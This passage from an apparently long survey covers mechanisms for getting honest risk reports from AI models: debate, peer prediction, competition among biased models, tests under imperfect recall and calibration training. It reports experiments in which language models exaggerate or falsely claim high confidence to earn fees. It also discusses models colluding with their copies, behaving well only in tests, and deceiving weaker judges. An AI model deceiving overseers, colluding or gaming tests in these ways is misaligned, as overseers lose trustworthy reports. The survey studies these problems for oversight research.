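So far the overseer has learned only from the reports themselves. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models take turns arguing about a claim while a human judges who has won. Each model is rewarded only for winning. The three hoped that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

For example, a model might claim that none of 50,000 test transcripts shows it disabling its own logging. The overseer can't read them all, but an opponent only has to produce one transcript that shows this. If the claim rests on a long argument, the opponent can attack the weakest step, and the judge only has to examine that step. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge can settle far harder problems this way than by checking a single model's proof.

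Perfect play in a debate may require unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest model can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a much more powerful opponent, while the judge answers only a limited number of questions. A dishonest model can still make an argument with an error that neither side can find. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability of each. It works only if small changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion.

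That condition is a problem for risk estimates. Suppose a release is safe only if 100 independent safeguards all work. If each works with a probability of 99.9%, the risk is 9.5% and the developer goes ahead with the release, but if the probability is 99.8%, the risk is 18% and the developer blocks it. Debaters could agree on every fact about the safeguards and still disagree about that tenth of a percentage point, and the judge would have no way to settle the disagreement.

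Debate suits questions where one side can point to something the judge can check, such as a transcript, a line of code or a missing test. It works poorly for predicting how a model will behave in a situation nobody has set up, because neither side has such evidence. It also fails if both models prioritize the release over winning, because the opponent may then withhold such evidence.

### Competition among differently biased models

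Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study models that want to influence the user's decision instead of winning an argument. None has to share the user's preferences, but some weighted average of their preferences has to come close to them. In mathematical terms, the user's preferences lie near the *convex hull* of the models' preferences. If u(a, y) is the user's payoff from action a in state y, and U_i is the payoff of model i, there must be non-negative weights w_i that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

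$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours the drugs of the company behind it. One company's gain is another's loss, so these biases cancel out in the average.

Each provider commits to a way of answering that the user knows. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to complete openness. The models' average payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be if the user knew everything. Since that average is within ε of the user's own payoff (apart from the constant), the user loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned model. This argument requires that any one model could tell the user everything needed for the best decision, unless the user evaluates all the models first and then uses only the best one.

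In the release case, suppose two models have limits of 5% and 15%, which average to the overseer's limit of 10%. If both models commit to how they will answer, the overseer makes the right decision in every equilibrium. Without commitment, they couldn't even help the overseer distinguish a risk of 6% from one of 14%.

The guarantee is much weaker if all the models favour release too much. Suppose their limits are 15%, 20% and 30%, and the gain from a release is 10% − p. No average of these limits is below 15%, so the smallest possible ε is 0.025. The overseer could then lose up to 0.05 per decision, ten times its average gain from knowing p exactly. Training that rewards all models for approval could easily create this situation.

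Collina and colleagues tested the averaging assumption with 100 rewordings of one prompt, each of which led a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios slightly differently. A weighted mix of these scores came closer than any single version to the scores the model gave with the original prompt. The errors partly cancelled out, which is unsurprising because the target came from the same model. The mix also did better at matching people's average film ratings, which is stronger evidence.

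### Paying advisers for related answers

Peer prediction compares advisers' reports only with one another, but simply rewarding agreement doesn't elicit honest reports. Suppose half of all cases are high-risk, and two advisers each see the right signal with probability 0.8, with independent mistakes. If both report honestly, they agree in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of cases (both right or both wrong), but they could agree every time by always saying "low".

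The overseer can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which one adviser's answer to one question matches the other's answer to an unrelated question.

| What both advisers do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on unrelated questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "low" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say the opposite of what they see | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
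| Report an irrelevant feature that half of the cases have | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Honest reports now score higher than always saying "low". But reversed reports score the same as honest ones, and the advisers can score even higher by reporting something irrelevant that both can see perfectly, such as whether the case involves Python code. The method is also weaker for rare risks. If only 5% of cases are high-risk, the honest score falls to 0.03.

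More general versions base the reward on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one report helps to predict another. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains simply why this encourages honesty. An adviser that distorts what it saw is processing its data, and processing can only reduce the information the data contain about a peer's report. This argument covers an adviser that changes only its own report, but not two advisers that switch to a different shared signal.

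In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, each adviser gives its own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. In the example above, an adviser that sees "high" expects 68% of the others to see it too, while one that sees "low" expects 32%. If the truth is "high", 80% of a large group will say "high", but their average prediction (a geometric mean) is 58%. The answer score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share. An adviser that sees "high" therefore expects to score 0.13 by saying so and −0.43 by saying "low". The method needs many advisers with the same prior, and many copies of one model are not a substitute if they all see the same signal.

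### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, predict another model's answer. The expert estimates the probability of the second answer with and without seeing the first, and the increase in log probability is the first answer's peer-prediction score. In their main experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction worked better than asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly.

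A weak expert can be an advantage, because it can't solve the question itself and so depends more on the answer it sees. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was more than 100. But peer prediction's reliability varied a lot. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

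The method can also reward deception when enough models are deceptive. In a group of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover one model lying alone, not a group lying together.

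In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three different models with about 7 billion parameters judge whether answers were correct. For each pair of models, they counted the four possible combinations of judgments in a two-by-two table. The reward depends on the table's determinant, which is zero if either model always gives the same judgment. In the example with two advisers, honest reports give a determinant of 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, half of the 0.18 above. The models then adjusted their judgments to increase the reward, without retraining.

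Majority-vote accuracy was 70.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method, and 87.0% on a set of science questions, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA, a much harder test with four options per question, it was only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that the models' mistakes are independent once the truth is given, and justify this by running the models separately. But models can learn the same misconception from similar training data, and running them separately won't remove it. The questions in both projects were also mostly factual, so neither result shows that peer prediction would reveal a model's risk of causing harm.

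### What copies change

A developer can run a thousand copies of one model, question them separately and reset them after every answer. However, copies tend to share errors. If each copy's estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the correlation between the copies' errors is ρ = 0.8, averaging 100 copies reduces the typical error by only about 10%. Their agreement is then stronger evidence that they are similar than that they are right.

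Copies may also coordinate without any contact. In the release case with two private reports, a model that knows the other adviser is its copy can expect it to reason the same way. If the model says 8% when the risk is 20%, the copy will probably say 8% too, and both will get the release. Asking a different model may help, but AISI's open problems include how independent models have to be for such methods to work and how to prevent AI systems from colluding. AISI also warns that AI systems may coordinate differently from people, which would make collusion harder to detect.

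Separate questioning is more useful for testing whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose one copy gives a 20% chance of a hidden fault, and others give a 50% chance of an incident with the fault and a 2% chance without it. The overall risk should then be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%. If another copy gives 8%, the developer knows that at least one of the answers is wrong without waiting for an outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured such contradictions by how much a trader could profit from betting against the forecasts. More consistent forecasters also tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

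Consistency doesn't prove honesty, however. If the copies all put the chance of a fault at 12.5% instead of 20%, the overall risk comes to exactly 8% and no contradiction remains. A model can therefore pass the test by working out a consistent set of false estimates. The test may also fail an honest model whose estimates are noisy.

### Copies that can't tell a test from the real case

The similarity of copies can also help the overseer. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider a model that acts repeatedly without knowing whether it is in a test or in real use, and without remembering earlier rounds (*imperfect recall*). The developer deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned model gains R if it behaves badly after deployment, loses 1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and gets nothing if rejected.

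The model can't behave well only in tests, because every round looks the same to it. Its copies can't agree on which of them should misbehave either. It can only choose a probability q of behaving well, which gives it an expected payoff of

$$q^N\left[R(1-q)-q\right]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$$

With R = 9, the model passes a single test 45% of the time, ten tests 13% of the time, and 100 tests about once in 100,000 attempts. If it would rather behave well in deployment than not be deployed, it may pass every test, but it will then behave well in deployment too.

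With imperfect recall, the developer doesn't have to commit to a testing plan. Without it, the developer could keep the model uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random, but it would then have to commit to its plan. A misaligned model would behave well until the last round that could be a test, so the developer would learn nothing from a pass and would have no reason to deploy a model it didn't already trust.

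The method still works if the model's input contains clues about where it is, as long as every clue that can appear in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. This could take very many tests. If a clue is always present in real use but in only one test in 1,000, a model that misbehaves only when the clue is present has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests. If the clue never appears in tests, no number of them will detect this misbehavior.

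To apply this to risk estimates, the developer would mix the real release with many invented ones whose risks the developer knows, ask the model about each, and treat any understated risk in the invented ones as a failed test. A model trying to get released could then lie about the real case only if it risked being caught lying about an invented one. But the developer would have to invent releases that the model can't distinguish from its own, and know their true risks.

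## Experiments in advice games: people, learning algorithms and language models

The theory in the previous sections describes advisers that work out what to say to best serve their own interests, and overseers that know how to interpret them. Experiments can test whether real advisers behave like this. In most of the experiments below, biased advisers reveal more than they would in any equilibrium. The main exception is a language model that earns a fee whenever a user relies on it, even if it then fails.

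### People reveal more than equilibrium predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's game in the laboratory. The adviser saw a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and sent a message naming one or more of them. The overseer then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The overseer earned most by choosing the number the adviser saw, while the adviser earned most if the overseer's choice was higher by a fixed amount d. Cai and Wang used four values of d.

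| d | What the adviser can reveal in the most informative equilibrium | Predicted correlation between the number and the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | the exact number | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | whether it is at most 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | whether it is 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 |

As predicted, people passed on less information as d rose, but they still passed on some at d = 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium. When the message was "5", the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and 7 or 9 in 11%. The true number averaged 3.25 in these cases, whereas under babbling it would have averaged 5. At d = 4, an adviser who sees a 1 wants the choice to be 5, so many of these advisers were probably sending the number they wanted chosen, while others were telling the truth.

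Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of the players by how many steps ahead they reasoned. The simplest advisers always tell the truth, and the simplest overseers always believe them. Advisers who reason one step further name the number they want a believer to choose, and overseers who do so subtract d from the number they hear. Because the experiment paired people at random, a truthful adviser might meet a suspicious overseer, or an exaggerating adviser might meet a believer. The gains and losses from these mismatches roughly cancelled out, which would explain why average earnings were very close to the equilibrium prediction even though the players didn't follow the equilibrium.

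The data also fitted well with a different explanation, that players understand each other correctly but make random errors, so the experiment doesn't settle why people reveal so much. Inexperience seems an unlikely reason, since Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. Giving the advisers only noisy information about the number made no noticeable difference either.

The finding has held up since Cai and Wang published it in 2006. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese players in games with five numbers and with three. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, cite a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim among their evidence for both patterns: people reveal less as preferences diverge, but often more than the best equilibrium allows.

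However, this extra information may not last under all conditions. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two advisers with privately known preferences send messages simultaneously to the same overseer. The advisers exaggerated consistently, as in the other experiments, but here the exaggeration grew over time and communication unravelled. An overseer can't subtract a bias it doesn't know, and the developer in the release case has the same problem.

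### Algorithms that learn to talk inside the game

Unlike people, simple learning algorithms start without a language or habits of honesty, and they change their messages only in response to the payoffs they earn. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated two such algorithms playing Crawford and Sobel's game, one as the adviser and one as the overseer. Neither had any memory of past encounters, so reputation and punishment could play no part. The algorithms converged to equilibrium play, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the messages carried about as much information as in the best or second-best equilibrium, so at those biases, at least, the algorithms didn't share the human tendency to reveal too much.

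Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reached a different result by changing the overseer. Their adviser uses Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps an estimate of what each message earns in each state, usually sends the messages with the highest estimates, and sometimes tries others. The overseer doesn't have to learn, because it always responds in the best way to how the adviser currently uses messages, though it doesn't plan ahead.

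If the adviser and the decision-maker have the same preferences, the messages become informative even if they start out meaningless. This is more encouraging than the theory, in which babbling is always an equilibrium and nothing forces the parties out of it. If their preferences differ, Calvano and colleagues prove that the adviser never settles into an equilibrium. The meanings of the messages keep changing in cycles, but communication remains highly informative.

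The benefit depends on the overseer keeping up with these changes. A developer that interpreted "8%" using last year's record could be badly misled by an adviser that now used "8%" differently, even if each year's reports were informative in themselves. Condorelli and Furlan's overseer had to learn from its own payoffs, which is probably closer to a developer's position, and its adviser ended up sending vaguer messages.

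### Language models state the truth plus their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser. As in the earlier sections, the state s is between 0 and 1, the overseer does best when the action equals s, and the adviser does best when it equals s + b, where b is the adviser's bias. They told the model the exact values of s and b and the adviser's best action, and asked for one short message with no explanation. They tested five biases from 0 to 0.12, using the same 200 states for each. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third said that accurate and honest communication was important.

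They registered the plan for the first 12,000 messages in advance, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added two more versions of the prompt and four *reasoning models* (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which work through a problem before answering, bringing the total to 39,569 messages.

A statistical procedure, rather than a person or model, played the overseer. The researchers fitted it to a sample of each model's messages and the true states behind them, then used it to estimate the states behind the remaining messages. To measure how much the messages revealed, they divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated the share of uncertainty about the correct bin that the messages removed. A score of 1 means that the messages always identified the bin, and 0 means that they revealed nothing about it.

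| Bias b | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but much more slowly than in equilibrium. With b = 0.12, they carried about four and a half times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their payoff, instead of stressing honesty, had a negligible effect.

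These figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages, above the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance. In a separate comprehension test, which asked what each party wanted, it answered correctly only 7% of the time.

The models hardly ever used intervals. They added their bias to the truth: with s = 0.40 and b = 0.12, a typical message was "0.52". With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of s + b, so the models must have added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty. They had been told the true state but reported a different number, so the reports were informative but not honest. In Cai and Wang's classification, this is the adviser one step above truth-telling, which names the action it wants a trusting listener to take.

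An overseer with enough past messages and true states can undo this exaggeration by subtracting a constant. It reads "0.52" as 0.40 and chooses the action it would have chosen if it knew the true state. The statistical procedure did almost exactly this, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Even an overseer that took every number literally would have done better than in equilibrium. With b = 0.12, its expected squared error would be 0.12², or about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the equilibrium with two intervals.

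This strategy isn't an equilibrium, because an adviser that knew the overseer was subtracting 0.12 would do better by adding 0.24. The overseer would then subtract 0.24, the adviser would add still more, and the reports would eventually cluster at the top of the scale. The models stopped at the first step, adding only b. The prompts didn't say whether the overseer knew b, and adding b was the best reply if a model expected the overseer to believe its report.

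The correction also works only if the bias is constant. If half the messages came from a model with b = 0.01 and half from one with b = 0.12, "0.52" could mean 0.51 or 0.40. Subtraction fails at the top of the scale too, as in Kartik's model of lying costs. A model that adds 0.12 would report 100% safety for every risk below 12%, so the developer could not tell whether the risk was above its 10% limit.

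### Hinting at the equilibrium

To test whether the models could play the equilibrium at all, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals it has. Reasoning models then often stated one of the correct intervals. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never did.

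A model might produce the right intervals by copying a known formula, so the researchers also gave the models a false hint. The hint stated a number of intervals that was too high by two, which is impossible at every bias they used. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may therefore have succeeded with the correct hint either by calculating the intervals or by recalling the formula, which is standard and very likely in its training data.

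Following the correct hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The statistical overseer removes the exaggeration whatever the model does, so stating only an interval just adds the overseer's errors to the model's loss (0.050 instead of 0.014 with b = 0.12, as calculated earlier). Because openness led to lower loss in this experiment, the results can't show what the models would do if vagueness did. The researchers acknowledge this and propose testing that case next.

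The researchers also found a mistake in their analysis of messages from the experiments with hints. The original procedure took the first number in each message and treated these numbers as points on one scale, so "Interval 7" became 7, while "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" became 0.51. With b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the procedure found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. A corrected procedure that handles each message format separately found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers then checked this result without a statistical estimate, by searching the messages directly for correct intervals. The mistake affected only the experiments with hints, since the messages in the main experiment were nearly all plain numbers.

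A developer could make the same kind of mistake. Models can switch between "8%", "low" and "between 5% and 10%", and a procedure fitted to one format may misread the others without producing a warning.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study an adviser with a simpler incentive, a fee it earns whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. In their Confidence Game, the user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always succeeds but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or delegate it for a fee of 0.10. The adviser has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. It knows whether the task is easy or hard, and reports either "85%" or "15%" to the user.

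The user should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. Delegating an easy task leaves her 0.25 better off on average than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one leaves her 0.45 worse off. She doesn't know whether the adviser is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy (80% of the time for an able adviser and 20% for a less able one). She learns about both from its reports and results, but she sees a result only when she delegates. The game has two rounds, so the adviser's behavior in the first round affects whether it gets work in the second.

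Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user expects every report to be true, she takes "85%" to mean that the task is easy and attributes any failure to the 15% chance of bad luck. A strategic adviser with a hard task would therefore say "85%", because it can collect the fee and fail without losing her trust. The report even improves the adviser's reputation for ability, because able advisers get more easy tasks.

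This differs from the reputation models described earlier, in which the overseer eventually learns the truth and can identify a lie. The user here sees only success or failure, and an honest adviser sometimes fails too.

How much a strategic adviser lies depends on what a failure would cost it. If the user's trust is so high that it would survive a failure, the adviser claims 85% on every hard task. If a failure would lose her trust, it has to weigh the present fee against the next one. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first round and 1 − δ the weight on the second. A false "85%" earns the fee now but leads to a failure with probability 0.85, so always lying is worthwhile if

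$$\delta>0.85\,(1-\delta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta>0.46$$

Below that level, the adviser lies only some of the time. It would lose too much from failures if it always lied, but if it never lied, the user would forgive every failure and lies would go unpunished.

An adviser may also understate its chances, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of all advisers are honest. Otherwise, the user still associates "85%" with easy tasks because of the honest advisers' reports, and claiming 15% would only discourage the user.

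### How one language model played it

Arghal and colleagues tested one language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They gave it the rules, its true chance of success and the user's current beliefs about it. They also told it that it was a strategic adviser whose report need not be true, and that it should maximize its total payoff. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight δ, and collected 3,999 valid reports. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy ones, so it almost never understated its chances.

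The table shows how often it claimed 85% on a hard task, and how often an adviser in equilibrium would.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust would survive a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust would survive a failure: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A failure would lose trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| A failure would lose trust: equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

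In both situations the model lied more when δ was above the threshold, although in the first its reputation was never at risk. The close match in the lower rows means less than it seems to, because below the threshold the equilibrium rates range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates hardly varied.

The model's forecasts suggest that it lied less than the equilibrium prescribes because it was too pessimistic. Before each report, it had to state what it expected to earn from either answer. In cases where the user was certain to act on "85%", the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of that fee. When its forecasts favoured one answer, it gave that answer 95% of the time. But the model wrote the forecasts and the report in the same response, so it might have chosen its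 forecasts to fit the report.

The 56% also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Other versions with the same payoffs led the model to claim high confidence on 62% to 86% of the hard tasks. Arghal and colleagues discarded one version that gave the payoffs but not the user's aims, because the model often assumed that a dishonest adviser had to say the opposite of the truth. The 56% they feature is the lowest of the five figures they report, so it is better evidence that the model will lie in this game than of how often it will lie.

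In the test on real tasks, Arghal and colleagues asked the model 478 different multiple-choice mathematics questions, with and without the game, and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1. With the game, overconfidence doubled and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers halved. Most of the increase in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The game raised average confidence by 0.035 and lowered accuracy by 0.061, for reasons they could not identify.

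The loss of information doesn't depend on that drop in accuracy. In the game, the model reported a confidence of exactly 1 in 56% of cases, and 94% of its reports were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% outside the game. When the model reported a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

### What the false confidence costs the user

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the model's reports at face value loses 68% of what she would gain by delegating to an honest adviser. They combined the model's measured reports with an idealized user, since no real users took part, and averaged over different levels of trust. With the other prompts, the loss was as high as 85%.

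A user who understood how the model reports would recover only part of this loss. Suppose a less able adviser, whose tasks are easy 20% of the time, reports as the model did. When it reports "85%", its real chance of success is only 36%. A user who knows this will do every task herself, which avoids the failures but also gives up the gains on the easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues attribute 71% of the loss to information that the reports no longer contain and that no user could recover. That share rises from 59% when the user thinks few advisers are honest to 95% when she thinks most are.

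A more capable adviser does less harm, because fewer of its tasks are hard. If all advisers were strategic, a user who trusted their reports would be better off with no adviser unless at least 64% of the advisers were able. Even if every adviser were able, she would lose 36% of the gains from honest reports.

### Why the two results differ

In both studies, models that had the correct information gave false reports. The studies differ on how much an overseer can still learn from those reports.

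The payoffs are probably the main reason. In Crawford and Sobel's game, an adviser with s = 0.30 and b = 0.12 wants an action of 0.42. It would lose heavily if the overseer mistook its case for one with s = 0.90, so it has to make the two distinguishable. In the Confidence Game, the fee is the same for an easy task and a hard one, and an adviser with a hard task wants to look like one with an easy task. This adviser resembles the model that benefits from release whatever the risk, except that the adviser also cares about the next round.

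The form of the report also contributes. Different states still get different reports if 0.12 is added to each number, while changing "15%" to "85%" makes a hard task look the same as an easy one. But the form can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics test allowed any number and the model still moved most of its reports to a few high values.

The second round should make the model more cautious, and to some extent it seems to have done so. As the weight on the first round rose from 5% to 65%, the rate of false high reports rose by about 15 percentage points. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game had only one round, so the risk of losing the overseer's trust can't explain the models' openness there. Their statistical overseer also had an unusual advantage, since it could compare many messages with the exact truth, whereas the user in the Confidence Game learns only whether a delegated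 task succeeded.

No model took part in both studies, so differences between the models may also matter. Neither study included human overseers, who might do worse than the idealized ones. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too much.

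Lorè and colleagues' own experiment tested a different kind of talk, the announcement of intentions. Pairs of small open-weight models played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and could announce their intentions before each round. A model changed its action from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. This result provides little evidence about risk estimates, because a model can make an announced intention true by acting on it but can't do the same for a statement about the risk of its release.

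The release case has features of both games. A model that accepts risks up to 30% has an incentive to help the developer tell a 20% risk from a 60% one, but also to make every risk below 30% look equally safe, as in the Confidence Game. The openness that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that such a model would reveal a 20% risk.

### Instructed and acquired preferences

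Both language-model studies gave the model its preference in the prompt, so they can't show whether deployed models have such preferences. A model that exaggerates after such a prompt may just be following instructions, particularly in the Confidence Game, where the prompt described the model as strategic. The experiments show that models can work out which false statement serves a given preference and that, in these settings, their training doesn't prevent them from making it.

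A preference acquired in training might also be harder to correct for. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' models were given the value of b and added almost exactly that amount, but a model with an acquired preference would have no such number to work from. Its bias could vary between topics or model versions, in which case subtracting a constant would not correct it.

On the mathematics questions, Arghal and colleagues treated the model's confidence outside the game as its real estimate and measured how far the game moved it. If training had already given the model a reason to sound confident, that confidence would be inflated too, and the comparison would miss the inflation. The model's overconfidence of 0.096 outside the game might include some of this inflation, or it might be ordinary error.

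The learning algorithms come closer to having an acquired preference, because their payoffs directly shaped their messages. Condorelli and Furlan's adviser learned to reveal only about as much as an equilibrium allows, at least at intermediate biases. If language models are open mainly out of habit, further training that rewarded them for getting approval could erode that habit in the same way. But the algorithms began with no language and no training in honesty, so they are a poor guide to whether or how quickly this would happen. Researchers can test this more directly by training a hidden aim into a language model and then questioning it, although they still have to choose the aim.

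## Experiments in training models to state calibrated probabilities

Developers can also train a model directly to state accurate probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), showed that large models were already well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format and could often judge whether their own answers were true. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that further training can damage calibration. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.007 to 0.074 during the training that turned it into an assistant. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, now the standard way to train reasoning models, can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter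 model this way, and its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got most of them wrong.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, so they end up with models that guess.

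OpenAI's summary of the work compares two of its models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking the models by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. These are the scores of 0.1 and −0.9 from the section on scoring, multiplied by ten, and they have the same drawback that the overseer learns only whether the model's confidence is above 90%.

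Better grading wouldn't remove every error. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model will make mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once in its training text. But the model could at least indicate that it was unsure about them.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a probability with each answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

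$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Whichever answer the model gives, its expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected score is then p², so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average if the model states 20%, but −0.6 if it states 100%.

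The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a 0% chance of being right. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would bring this problem back, because the logarithmic penalties are larger. A model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would then score higher on average by giving an answer it knew was wrong.

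Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. That error equals the share of wrong answers, as we would expect if the model claimed near certainty every time. Training with the combined reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03.

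The improvement was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. The model's confidence levels were also inconsistent more often on unfamiliar questions. Its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the combined reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the calibration error of the model trained with the combined reward rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

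### Training only the confidence

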